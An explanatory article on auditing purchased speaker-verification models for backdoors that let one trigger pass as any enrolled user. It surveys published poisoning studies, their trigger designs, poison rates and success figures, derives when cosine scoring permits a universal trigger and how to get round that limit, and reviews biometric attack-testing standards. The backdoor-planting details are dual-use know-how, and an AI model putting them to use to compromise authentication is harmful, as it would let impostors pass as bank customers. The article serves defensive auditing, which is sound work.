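# Auditing third-party speaker models for backdoors that accept any speaker: what biometric attack testing offers and where it fails

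## Speaker verification, spoofing tests and backdoors

Speaker verification is the task of automatically deciding whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. Banks and call centres use it to check callers, and phones and smart speakers use it to recognise their owners. Verification differs from speech recognition, which turns speech into text, and from speaker identification, which picks a speaker out of a known group.

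A speaker verification system is built around a neural network, which the organisation using it has often bought or downloaded from someone else. Whoever trained the network could have planted a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen input called the trigger. The worst case for a verification system is a trigger that passes as any enrolled user, or nearly any. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023) called this a universal identity in *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*.

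Biometrics, the field of recognising people by their bodies and behaviour, already has ways to test products against attackers. The main ones for voice are the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 and the ASVspoof challenges, which are public competitions in detecting faked speech. An auditor vetting a bought speaker model will probably use these first.

### Training, enrolment and verification

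A verification system is created in three stages. In the first, training, a developer feeds a network recordings of many speakers, often thousands. *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (Marras, Korus and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method. The network first learns to identify the speaker of each recording from a fixed list. The developer then discards the last layer, which names the speaker, and keeps the output of the layer before it, called the embedding. The embedding is a list of numbers that represents the speaker's voice, and its length is the same however long the recording is. In a good model, two recordings of the same person have similar embeddings and recordings of different people do not, even for people who were not in the training data. A commercial model needs this property because the buyer's customers are almost never in the training data.

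In the second stage, enrolment, a new user records a few utterances and the model computes an embedding for each. Many systems store the average of these embeddings, which *CBW* (2025), a paper on protecting voice datasets from unauthorised use, calls the user's voiceprint. Others keep every embedding and use the best match, which gives an impostor several chances to resemble the victim instead of one.

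Verification happens each time somebody claims to be that user. The model computes an embedding *e* from the new utterance, the probe, and the system compares it with the stored embedding *v*. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which *ReDimNet2+* (2026) still uses for a current model:

$$s(e,v)=\frac{e\cdot v}{\|e\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only their directions matter. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means they are unrelated. The system accepts the probe if the score exceeds a threshold.

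Suppose embeddings had three numbers (real ones have hundreds) and Anna's stored embedding were (0.8, 0.6, 0). Anna calls her bank with a slight cold, and the model turns her voice into (0.6, 0.8, 0). All the vectors here have length 1, so the score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 = 0.96. Then Bruno calls and claims to be Anna, but speaks in his own voice, which the model turns into (0, 0.6, 0.8). His score is 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank accepts Anna and rejects Bruno. The bank would also accept any other sound that the model maps close enough to the direction of Anna's stored embedding, even if it isn't a voice.

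### Error rates and the threshold

To choose the threshold, a tester scores many pairs of recordings whose speakers are known. For example, ten genuine attempts might score 0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55 and 0.42, and ten impostor attempts might score 0.58, 0.47, 0.39, 0.33, 0.28, 0.24, 0.19, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.03. The false accept rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects.

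| Threshold | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 20% |

Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate. The equal error rate is the value at which the two rates are equal, 10% in this example. *Enkidu* (2025), a paper on protecting voices from cloning, sets its threshold at that point. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) names a second common criterion, the minimum detection cost, which weights each error by how serious the tester assumes it to be and how often the tester expects genuine users and impostors.

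Developers usually report a speaker model's equal error rate, but a bank would be unlikely to run its system at the threshold that produces it. In *Beyond ROC-AUC*, Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026) tested two freely available models, ECAPA-TDNN and the older x-vector, on a million impostor pairs and about 310,000 genuine ones. The equal error rates were 0.9% and 8.4%, respectively. When they set each threshold to accept one impostor pair in 1,000, ECAPA-TDNN accepted 94.9% of genuine pairs and x-vector accepted 45.3%, which would make x-vector close to useless for a login. Auditors can also use the paper's rule of thumb that the smallest false accept rate a test can resolve is roughly one divided by the number of impostor trials.

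These rates count only "zero-effort" impostors, people like Bruno who claim another identity without trying to sound like the victim. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses this measure in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* of July 2025, which require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better. NIST gives the omission of active impersonation as one reason not to trust biometrics as the sole means of authentication. The rate also omits backdoors. A test on a million pairs of recordings can measure precisely how often a model confuses ordinary voices, but it would not detect a backdoor triggered by a sound missing from those recordings.

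### Three ways to be wrongly accepted

An attacker can imitate the victim rather than rely on luck. *MASTERKEY* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the main techniques. In a replay attack, the attacker plays a recording of the victim. Speech synthesis produces new sentences in the victim's voice, and voice conversion makes someone else's speech sound like the victim's while keeping the words. Biometric testers call all of these presentation attacks, commonly known as spoofing. A presentation attack is a presentation to the sensor, here the microphone, intended to interfere with the system's operation.

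Unaided human mimicry is rather weak. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which professional impersonators raised the false accept rate only from 9.03% to 11.61%. Machine imitation is far more effective. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* includes his remark among the reasons banks are rethinking voiceprint authentication. However good the imitation, the attacker still needs a particular victim and some of that victim's speech.

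The attacker can also exploit the model's weak spots with an adversarial input, which is a recording altered, often too slightly for a listener to notice, so that the network computes the wrong embedding. Nobody has to tamper with the model's training, because neural networks generally have such weaknesses. In one early experiment that Kamel and colleagues describe, these alterations raised the rate of wrong acceptances from 4.88% to 94.63%.

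Most adversarial attacks target one victim, but Marras and colleagues created "master voices" that target many. They altered a recording step by step to raise its average similarity to a whole population of speakers, then tested it on people outside that population. With the threshold set for a false accept rate of 1%, their best master voices matched on average 69% of enrolled women and 38% of enrolled men. They attribute the gap between the sexes to an accidental bias in the speaker models. The effect builds on an older observation from biometric testing that some people ("wolves") match others unusually easily and some ("lambs") are unusually easy to match. This complicates an audit, because a supplier may not have planted a backdoor even if the auditor finds a sound that passes as two thirds of the women in a test.

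A backdoor is a weakness that somebody has deliberately put into a model. In the classic example, *BadNets* (2017) added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the finished classifier then assigned any image with the patch to a chosen class. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates backdoors from adversarial inputs by what the attacker controls. An adversarial attack changes only the input to a finished model, whereas a backdoor requires influence over training and, later, over the input too. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) removed the need to control the input in speech-recognition models by making one person's ordinary voice the trigger.

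BadNets tied its image patch to a class that existed during training, but a speaker verification model has no class for a customer who enrols later. Its maker therefore cannot tie a trigger directly to that customer, as Zhao and colleagues point out. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses clicking sounds as triggers and gets round this problem by targeting the training speaker who most resembles the victim. An attacker who uses a universal identity does not need to choose a victim.

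### The supplier's model and the buyer's view of it

Organisations use other people's speaker models mostly because training one takes a great deal of speech and computing power, according to Zhao and colleagues. Guo and colleagues add that a provider needs outside recordings to serve customers of every age and accent. Good models are also free. SpeechBrain's *spkrec-ecapa-voxceleb*, an ECAPA-TDNN model, is on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a licence that allows commercial use, and an undated listing there shows a download count of 1.83 million.

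Copies of SpeechBrain's model also circulate. The page for OpenT2S's *Speaker Verification with ECAPA-TDNN embeddings on Voxceleb* gives an equal error rate of 0.80%. Astrolabos' *ECAPA-TDNN speaker verification* comes in a different file format, with a statement that nobody changed the weights (the numbers the network learned in training) and a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file. Nothing suggests that anything is wrong with any of these files. A buyer can check the error rate by running the model on the benchmark, and can use the checksum to confirm that the file is the one Astrolabos published. To confirm that the weights are unchanged, the buyer would have to compare them, or the model's outputs, with SpeechBrain's original. Even a perfect match would not show how the original behaves on a sound nobody has tried.

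Others buy verification as a service, in a market that is contested but still active. NIST's guidelines forbid voice comparison. Amazon stopped taking new customers for its Voice ID service in May 2025 and set its closure for 20 May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. However, Microsoft's *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026) announced voice enrolment and verification for its contact-centre product, with a public preview from 31 August 2026.

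The audit has to address the case where the supplier controlled all of the suspect model's training, including the recordings, labels and code. Zhao and colleagues make the same assumption for companies that lack computing power and adopt a third party's model. This is a stronger attacker than the one in *GDBack* (2026), which concerns speaker identification and lets the attacker contaminate only a small part of the training data. An auditor should assume the stronger attacker, because a supplier in charge of training can do everything a data contaminator can and more. Whether the supplier is the culprit matters little to the buyer, since an honest firm that trained on poisoned recordings would also deliver a backdoored model.

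Buyers have different levels of access to the model. A buyer who has the weights can compute the embedding of any sound and examine the network's internals. With only a query interface, the buyer sends audio and gets back a score or, on the most restrictive interfaces, only accept or reject. Amazon's service was query-only. The model stayed with Amazon, and customers could set an acceptance threshold from 0 to 100, as documented on AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration* page. Kamel and colleagues draw these distinctions for attackers, who have to work much harder when they see less, as do auditors.

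Neither the supplier nor the auditor knows who will enrol. The supplier therefore has little use for a backdoor that works on one named person, and the auditor has to enrol stand-ins and hope they resemble the eventual customers. The attack also does not require tampering with customers' stored profiles. In the scenario Guo and colleagues describe, the attacker contacts the service, gives the name of an enrolled user and plays the trigger.

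A call that triggers a backdoor is much like a replay attack, because in both cases the system receives a sound and a claimed identity, then accepts or rejects the speaker. Presentation attack tests count these outcomes. Testers know how to make replays and can produce hundreds of them. Whoever planted a backdoor knows its trigger, but an auditor may not know whether the trigger is a voice, a phrase or a tone, or whether it exists. It is therefore unclear whether a test built to catch people imitating a victim can find a backdoor planted by the model's own maker.

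## How an implanted universal identity behaves

Researchers have planted backdoors in their own verification models since 2020, and their experiments are the best guide to the backdoors an auditor might face. They generally train the network to tell speakers apart as usual while also rewarding it for matching the trigger to many different people. These two aims conflict, and the studies differ mainly in how they get around this.

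### Twenty tones for twenty groups of speakers

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*, first tried tying one quiet tone to every speaker in the training data. They tested this on TIMIT, in which 630 people each read ten sentences in good recording conditions, and on VoxCeleb, which comes from YouTube videos and is much noisier. On TIMIT the tone never passed as an enrolled speaker. On VoxCeleb it passed 99.5% of the time with an older network design called the d-vector, but the equal error rate rose from 12.0% to 21.1%, a level few buyers would accept. With the x-vector design, the equal error rate rose almost as much, but the tone passed only 2.5% of the time.

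Their own method divides the training speakers into 20 groups of similar voices and gives each group a different tone. An attacker doesn't know which group a customer resembles, so the attacker plays all 20 tones in turn and succeeds if any of them passes. The attack succeeded against 63.5% of enrolments on TIMIT and 52.0% on VoxCeleb with the d-vector, and against 47.3% and 45.0% with the x-vector. The equal error rate rose by about one percentage point in three of these four cases and by 4.4 points in the other.

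Using more groups raised the success rate and hardly changed the equal error rate, but it made the attack slower. According to *MASTERKEY*, 40 six-second tones take four minutes, and Fortier and colleagues consider even 25 separate attempts unrealistic against a typical system. Pure tones are also among the easier triggers for an auditor to guess.

### One face that matches everybody

In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) got a single trigger to work, though with faces rather than voices. The trigger was the attacker's own face. Each of the three played the attacker in one set of experiments, supplying ten photos for training and three new ones for the test, taken with different cameras, lighting and poses. The new photos matter because a door camera takes a fresh picture every time, so a backdoor that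 responded only to the training photos would be of little use there.

With 3% of the training pairs altered, each of three new photos passed as 85% to 98% of the 5,749 people enrolled, compared with fewer than 2% in a clean network. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by less than 1.5 percentage points. The least successful photo showed its owner from the side, whereas most training photos were frontal. When the attacker could try all three photos, the success rate reached about 99%.

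This network computes a list of features for each photo. It compares the two lists by passing their differences through further layers, not by cosine similarity. These layers output the probability that the photos show the same person. Guo, Tondi and Barni trained the backdoor into these layers and left the feature-computing part unchanged. Most speaker verification systems have no such layers, so it was not obvious that the attack would work on them.

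### The universal identity in speech

Zhao and colleagues presented their universal identity at the 2022 Interspeech conference. They used the d-vector design with cosine scoring and made an attacker's speech the trigger. They trained three versions, which differ in how much of that person's speech activates the backdoor. The table gives their results for the more effective of two training procedures, alongside the earlier attacks.

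| Model | TIMIT: equal error rate | TIMIT: attack success | VoxCeleb: equal error rate | VoxCeleb: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.3% | 2.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| One tone for all speakers | 7.7% | 0.0% | 21.1% | 99.5% |
| One tone per group | 5.3% | 63.5% | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| Any utterance by the attacker | 4.6% | 91.0% | 13.9% | 74.8% |
| A fixed set of recordings | 4.5% | 92.0% | 14.4% | 87.4% |
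| A single recording | 4.8% | 87.8% | 14.3% | 83.1% |

The attack worked best with the fixed set of recordings. On TIMIT, it succeeded 92.0% of the time and the equal error rate rose only from 4.3% to 4.5%. On VoxCeleb, it succeeded 87.4% of the time and the equal error rate rose from 12.0% to 14.4%. Zhao and colleagues' text pairs the 87.4% success rate with an error rate of 13.9%, but that error rate belongs to the any-utterance version, which succeeded 74.8% of the time. The less effective procedure, which kept the standard training objective, succeeded between 10% and 36% of the time. A supplier who can rewrite the objective therefore has an advantage over someone who can only contaminate the data.

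These success rates overstate how often a single recording would pass, because an attack counted as successful if any of the attacker's ten recordings passed. If the ten tries were independent, a 22% pass rate per recording would produce 92% overall. The tries are surely not independent, so the true rate per recording is higher than 22%, but the attack would succeed less than 92% of the time against a bank that blocks callers after three failures. The single-recording version avoids this problem because repeating the same file gives the same result. Its success rates of 87.8% and 83.1% are probably the most informative figures in the table.

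The comparison with the clean model is also inexact. The figures in the clean row are identical to Zhai and colleagues' d-vector figures, although they trained on 500 VoxCeleb speakers and Zhao and colleagues trained on 1,000. The 4.0% success rate in that row also measures how often tones were accepted, whereas a model with an equal error rate of 12% accepts an ordinary stranger's voice about 12% of the time at the corresponding threshold, and more often if the stranger has ten tries. The backdoor still makes a large difference on VoxCeleb, but a smaller one than the increase from 4.0% to 87.4%.

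Finally, these models are weak. The ECAPA-TDNN model that Ahmed and Imtiaz tested had an equal error rate of 0.9%. When a model already confuses one stranger in eight, a backdoor can be hidden among its ordinary errors.

### How much of a voice opens the backdoor

An auditor would need different test audio to detect each of the three versions. If any utterance by one person works, an auditor who tests the model with that person's voice will see it match one enrolled speaker after another, whatever the words. The test voices still have to include that person, or perhaps somebody who sounds very similar. If only a fixed set of recordings works, the model will reject the right voice speaking the wrong sentence. If only a single recording works, the auditor has to present that recording or another sound that the network maps close to it.

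The narrower triggers are also easier to plant. Zhao and colleagues found that the single recording and the fixed set worked better than the any-utterance version when they altered little of the training data. They explain that the network only has to memorise a few recordings, rather than learn to recognise anything one person might say.

If an attacker has to deliver the trigger through a microphone or a phone line, the backdoor must tolerate the changes that equipment makes to the recording. A range of similar sounds will therefore activate it.

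The evidence for the any-utterance version is weaker than its name suggests, because Zhao and colleagues measured attack success with the same ten recordings they had used in training. TIMIT has only ten recordings of each person. Better evidence that a network can learn a person as a trigger comes from the tests on new photos in the face study and from *You Are the Trigger*, which used the speech-recognition models Whisper-medium and Parakeet. In recordings of the target person from sessions kept out of training, the backdoor responded to 90.2% in Whisper-medium and 97.0% in Parakeet. For other speakers in the same collection, the rates were 1.7% and 0%. Two minutes of real speech from the target, supplemented with cloned speech, were enough to train the backdoor. These models transcribe speech rather than verify speakers, but they are far stronger than a d-vector model trained on TIMIT.

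### *MASTERKEY* and its 53 models

*MASTERKEY* (2023), the largest of these experiments, poisoned 53 models covering six network designs and a range of settings. In each model, it attacked 310 speakers who had enrolled after training. The trigger is a sentence of about three seconds in a synthetic voice, with an embedding near the middle of the embeddings of a large population.

The headline result is a 100% success rate when the trigger makes up 15% of each speaker's training audio (the poison rate) and about 50% when it makes up 3%. The 100% figure comes mainly from the d-vector. The table shows all six designs at the 15% poison rate, trained with a type of objective commonly used for verification.

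| Design | Clean: equal error rate | Clean: speakers matched by the trigger | Poisoned: equal error rate | Poisoned: speakers matched by the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-vector | 4.75% | 0% | 5.67% | 100% |
| VGG-M | 9.37% | 52.2% | 8.46% | 87.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.37% | 4.68% | 8.7% | 78.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 7.83% | 0% | 6.8% | 72.4% |
| AERT | 11.3% | 0% | 7.5% | 77.8% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 5.56% | 64.1% | 9.63% | 79.6% |

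The trigger already matched more than half the speakers in two of the clean models. Marras and colleagues exploited this kind of accidental match with their master voices. For ECAPA-TDNN, poisoning raised the trigger's success rate by only 15 percentage points and increased the equal error rate from 5.56% to 9.63%. A buyer who ran an ordinary benchmark on that model would probably reject it for inaccuracy without suspecting a backdoor.

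The designs also responded differently to lower poison rates. The attack's success rate against the d-vector fell from 100% to zero once the poison rate dropped below 9%. The other three designs tested this way still accepted the trigger for more than 40% of speakers at a poison rate of 1%.

The network apparently learned the trigger's voice rather than its words. The researchers poisoned one model with one sentence and then attacked it with four, all in the same synthetic voice. Every sentence worked, with a median similarity to the enrolled speakers of about 0.8. The trigger also worked when played through a loudspeaker up to a metre away, with success rates mostly above 80%, and over a phone call, with an average success rate above 60%.

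### What cosine scoring requires

Before settling on this trigger, *MASTERKEY* repeated the experiment with one tone for all speakers, and it failed again. On the paper's map of 15 speakers' embeddings, the tone was next to speaker 9 and far from nearly all the others. A short calculation shows why this tends to happen.

Suppose *n* people have enrolled, and scale their embeddings *v*₁ to *vₙ* to length 1, which does not change any cosine score. Let *u* be the trigger's embedding, also of length 1. The trigger passes as everyone if its score against every enrolled speaker exceeds the threshold *T*. Its average score must then exceed *T* as well, and that average is the same as the product of *u* with the speakers' mean embedding:

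$$u\cdot\bar v>T,\qquad \bar v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i$$

Because *u* has length 1, this product cannot be larger than the length of the mean embedding, so the mean embedding must be longer than *T*. Embeddings that point in many different directions cancel out and have a short mean, so a long mean is possible only if the speakers point in broadly the same direction. Squaring the length and multiplying out the sum makes this exact, for any positive threshold:

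$$T^2<\|\bar v\|^2=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar s$$

Here *s̄* is the average similarity between two different enrolled speakers. When many people have enrolled, 1/*n* is negligible and the condition becomes roughly *s̄* > *T*². This average must exceed 0.49 at a threshold of 0.7, but only about 0.06 at a threshold of 0.25.

Three customers with the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are at right angles, so their similarity to one another is zero. The direction closest to all of them is the diagonal, which scores 0.58 against each, so one trigger could be accepted as any of the three at a threshold of 0.5. With 15 customers at right angles, the highest score a single trigger can reach against all of them is 0.26, and with 100 it is 0.1.

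This is why the single tone failed. Ordinary training pushes speakers apart, while the poisoned recordings pull them all towards the tone. If ordinary training has the stronger effect, no point is close to every speaker, and the tone ends up near one speaker or none, as it did on TIMIT and in the map of 15 speakers. *MASTERKEY* counted a score above 0.75 as a match, so a single trigger could have matched all 15 only if their average similarity was at least 0.53. If the poisoned recordings have the stronger effect, the speakers crowd together and the model can no longer distinguish them well. Zhai and colleagues saw this on VoxCeleb and gave essentially the same explanation, without the algebra.

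The calculation also casts doubt on some of *MASTERKEY*'s success. *MASTERKEY* reports an experiment in which 921 people were enrolled in a model poisoned with the speech of 500 others. The trigger matched all 921, with an average score of 0.92. By the formula, the enrolled people's average similarity to one another must have been at least 0.85, well above the match threshold of 0.75. The model would probably also have accepted a great many ordinary impostors at that threshold, although a single utterance scores somewhat lower than the averaged embeddings stored at enrolment. In the preliminary study's clean model, the similarity between a newcomer and even the closest of 900 speakers averaged only a little over 0.7.

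The equal error rate can stay low despite this crowding, as long as genuine speakers still score higher than impostors. An auditor who uses the supplier's recommended threshold would see the problem in the false accept rate.

A model can meet the condition for a universal identity and still reject most impostors, because *T*² is smaller than *T*. With a threshold of 0.7 and an average similarity of 0.5 between strangers, the typical stranger is rejected, but a trigger in the middle of the speakers can pass. At a threshold of 0.25, the model needs so little crowding that it might not stand out from the ordinary differences between models.

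There are also ways round the condition:

- An attacker with several triggers needs crowding only within the group of speakers that each trigger covers, which is why Zhai and colleagues' tones did less damage to the equal error rate.
- A trigger that covers only some of the customers needs crowding only among those it covers. To match half of them at a threshold of 0.7, it needs an average similarity of 0.49 within that half. The average across all customers could be as low as about 0.12, if the trigger's scores against the other half average zero.
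- A network that scores the two inputs jointly is not bound by the condition at all. In the face study, the features of every photo were the same as in a clean network, because the backdoor was in the layers that compared them. An inspection of the features alone would have found nothing.

### Attacks on stronger models

Modern training makes the crowding harder to achieve. Developers now usually train face networks, and speaker networks such as ECAPA-TDNN, with an objective that enforces a margin between different people's embeddings. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tried to plant a trigger in five such face networks that would match everyone, both by altering the training data and by rewriting the training objective. The success rate never exceeded 15.2%, and it was highest in the networks that had learned their ordinary task least well.

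The networks had often still learned the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues also tested it in an attack where an accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger and the attacker later wears it to pass as the accomplice. This worked at least 95% of the time in the models trained on altered data. Those networks had placed faces with the trigger close to one another and far from everyone else, which cosine scoring does not prevent. A buyer who controls enrolment can guard against accomplices, but an attacker with a universal identity would not need an accomplice.

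The strongest evidence on a modern speaker model comes from Fortier and colleagues, who trained ECAPA-TDNN on 5,994 speakers. They report that Zhai and colleagues' grouping method did not work at this scale. They also tested their own method, which used a different clicking sound for each of 20 pairs of training speaker and victim. The equal error rate rose only from 2.38% to 2.61%, but most of the attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. When they chose the 20 most similar pairs they could find, several attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, though others still failed. Pairs that similar are rare. For most enrolled people, the closest training speaker had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7.

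Another experiment used a single click for all 20 targets, in a model that identifies speakers from a fixed list. The click led to the intended speaker 5.08% of the time, about one time in 20, and to one of the other 19 targets in nearly all other cases. The model had learned to associate the click with the attacker's 20 targets, but it could output only one speaker at a time.

Later work has mostly moved away from the universal identity. *GDBack*, from November 2026, reaches an average success rate of 97.00% on three network designs, including ECAPA-TDNN. Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, report success rates between 94.8% and 99.2% using slight, regular changes in a voice's pitch or loudness. Both attacks make a model name one chosen person from a fixed list, as Cai and colleagues note most backdoor research on speaker recognition does. Such results are weak evidence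 about verification. *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* found that methods designed for fixed lists perform poorly on face systems that must handle people they have never seen. Detection research also lags on verification. *STEP* (2026) still uses Zhai and colleagues' tones, on a d-vector model trained on TIMIT, as its verification test.

None of these studies planted a universal identity in a speaker model with an equal error rate near 1%, which is what a buyer would expect today. The failures on margin-trained face networks suggest that planting one is difficult with the methods tried so far, but it may still be possible, particularly at a low threshold. A supplier who delivers a scoring network along with the embeddings could avoid the geometric obstacle altogether.

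## How ISO/IEC 30107-3 and ASVspoof test against attacks

ISO/IEC 30107-3 tells laboratories how to test a product and what to report. ASVspoof's organisers score research teams' detectors on attacks that were not in the training data. Neither deals with a supplier who has tampered with the model, but an auditor can reuse much of their method.

### Attack species

ISO (2023) uses the term "presentation attack instrument" for the object or sound that an attacker presents, such as a silicone fingerprint, a printed photo or a voice recording. Instruments that share a production method but copy different people form a species. ISO's example is a set of fake fingerprints with different ridge patterns but the same material and manufacturing process, which testers often call the "recipe". If a tester used one speech synthesis program to clone the voices of 20 customers, the clones would form one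 species, and replayed recordings of the same customers would form another.

The tester chooses which types of attack to try. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose full text also appears as the Czech national standard *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), an evaluation can be a broad one for any use, one for a particular application, or a check of a supplier's claim about one category of attack. The report must state the kind of evaluation and the types of attack the laboratory tried.

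### Three levels of evaluation

The laboratory must also state which part of the product it tested, because the same attack can fail for different reasons in different parts.

The narrowest evaluation covers only the detection subsystem, the component that decides whether a presentation is an attack. For voice, this is usually a classifier that labels recordings as genuine or fake. The laboratory sees the subsystem's decisions and can run the test offline on stored recordings.

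A data capture subsystem also records the sample and checks its quality. When testing one, the laboratory may see only whether the product obtained a usable sample. If a replay fails, the laboratory then can't tell whether the product detected the replay or rejected the sample as too muffled.

A full system adds the comparison with the enrolled user. An impostor now has to be classified as natural by the detector, pass the quality checks and match the victim. The speaker model makes this comparison, so only a full-system evaluation exercises it. Testing the detection subsystem alone would give the same result whether or not the speaker model had a backdoor.

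### The error rates

For a detection subsystem, laboratories report two rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one species that the detector mistakes for genuine presentations:

$$\mathrm{APCER}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i$$

Here *N* is the number of attacks of that species, and *rᵢ* is 1 if the detector recognises attack *i* and 0 otherwise. A detector that misses 12 of 200 replays has an APCER of 6%. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the detector mistakes for attacks. If it flags nine of 300 genuine callers, its BPCER is 3%.

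The standard forbids laboratories from averaging the two rates. They may instead report the BPCER at a fixed APCER. For example, BPCER20 is the share of genuine presentations that the detector rejects when it lets through one attack in 20.

For a full verification system, the main figure is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of impostor attacks of one species that the system accepts. A laboratory can lower this rate as far as it likes by raising the threshold, so it must also report the ordinary false accept and false reject rates. The 2023 edition added the relative rate, RIAPAR, which is the IAPAR plus the false reject rate at the same threshold.

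RIAPAR is the sum of the IAPAR and the false reject rate. In the standard's illustrations, a very strict threshold gives an IAPAR of 0% but rejects 65% of genuine attempts, for a RIAPAR of 65%. A loose threshold gives 41% and 1%, for a RIAPAR of 42%, and a well-chosen one gives 3% and 4%, for a RIAPAR of 7%. The sum makes it clear when a supplier has achieved a low IAPAR by making the system reject nearly everyone. However, it treats an accepted attacker and a rejected customer as equally bad, so the loose threshold scores better than the strict one even though it accepts about four attacks in ten. A bank would want to see the two rates separately.

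### Why each species gets its own rate

ISO's introduction gives an example of two systems facing ten species, with 100 presentations of each. System 1 detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. System 2 detects 85% of attacks from every species. System 1 has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth species can defeat it every time. ISO therefore considers System 1 worse in a security analysis, unless something else prevents attackers from using that species. A backdoored model could be an extreme case of System 1, rejecting every attack except the trigger.

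When a laboratory wants a single figure for several species, the standard recommends the highest error rate among them rather than the average, because a competent attacker will choose whatever works best. An attacker who chose at random, or by what was easiest to make, would succeed less often.

The highest rate is only the highest among the species that the laboratory tried. Ordinary accuracy tests have less of this problem, because a tester can recruit people who represent the eventual users and expect similar error rates from another such group. There is no comparable population of attacks to sample from. According to ISO, a tester could easily define tens of thousands of fingerprint species from current materials by varying properties like mixture, thickness and moisture. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still would not apply to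 a new material.

Results also depend on the tester's skill. An APCER above zero proves that an attack can work, but a more practised tester might succeed far more often. ISO warns that error rates are "not necessarily reproducible by different test laboratories", even when the tests are similar. According to the full text, a detector's results also give no information about attacks that the laboratory did not test.

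This makes finding a working attack at least as important as measuring its success rate. The standard describes a two-phase procedure in which the laboratory first tries a range of instruments, then tests those that got through extensively and refines how it makes and presents them. In the strictest version, an attack counts as successful if it gets through once in each phase, so it takes few presentations to establish that an attack works repeatedly. An auditor who found one suspicious sound could follow the same procedure.

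### What the standard leaves out

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device during presentation and explicitly excludes "overall system-level security or vulnerability assessment". Planting a backdoor during training is therefore out of scope. Playing the trigger into a microphone is arguably in scope, but the standard offers no procedure for finding an unknown trigger.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 comes closest to covering a universal identity in a short clause on synthetic samples with abnormal characteristics. Such samples, for example a fingerprint with an unusually large number of features, need not resemble any human being and might match many enrolled people. Testing for them is optional, but a laboratory that does so must report whether the system accepted them and how much they raised the IAPAR.

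The standard also applies the terms "wolf" and "lamb" to instruments. An attacker presents a wolf artefact to match arbitrary users, and enrols a lamb artefact so that later attacks will match it easily. An attacker without access to the stored users can search for a wolf artefact by experimenting on similar systems, with a general population standing in for those users. This could reveal weaknesses that many models share, such as susceptibility to the master voices of Marras and colleagues, but it would not reveal a trigger that exists only in the suspect model.

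Injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera or microphone and feeds digital data into the system, are also outside the scope. CEN, the European standards committee, produced the technical specification CEN/TS 18099 for these attacks, and ISO began separate work on them. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) include CEN's definition of injection attack detection.

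Presentation and injection attacks are hard to distinguish in telephone systems, because the caller controls the microphone. An attacker can play a recording to a handset or send the file straight into the call, and the bank receives similar audio either way. The trigger might survive injection better, because no loudspeaker or room distorts it. An auditor of a call-centre model therefore has to consider both routes, even if the laboratory's report covers only one.

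### Common Criteria and attack potential

For a broader security assessment, ISO/IEC 30107-3 refers laboratories to Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating IT products. Common Criteria has seven assurance levels, from a basic functional test to a formally verified design. It also covers how the developer built the product and delivered it to the customer, which a test at the microphone does not. A companion series, ISO/IEC 19989, adapts the framework to biometrics, and iTeh's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* lists procurement teams among its intended users.

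Common Criteria evaluators rate each attack by its attack potential, which is roughly the capability that an attacker needs to carry it out. For biometrics, a scheme from the European research project BEAT awards points for six factors:

- the time the attack takes
- the attacker's expertise
- the attacker's knowledge of the product
- access to the product
- access to the victim's biometric characteristic
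- the attack's success rate

The resulting scale runs from "minimal" to "beyond high". Evaluators decide in advance how strong an attacker the product should resist and test only up to that level. They start with well-known attacks and are expected to devise others.

As a basic rule, one repeatable attack within the chosen attack potential is enough to fail a product, whatever its average performance. A product may do well in the functional tests and still fail because an evaluator makes a "golden fake" that gets through reliably. This rule suits backdoors well, since a trigger that let an attacker pass as one customer after another would fail the model, however accurate it was otherwise.

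The ratings suit backdoors less well. The BEAT scheme scores the effort of identifying an attack separately from the effort of using it. An outsider might need enormous effort to identify a trigger, but its maker already knows it and can use it with a phone call. An evaluator who tested only attacks rated up to "moderate" could reasonably exclude one that takes the supplier almost no effort.

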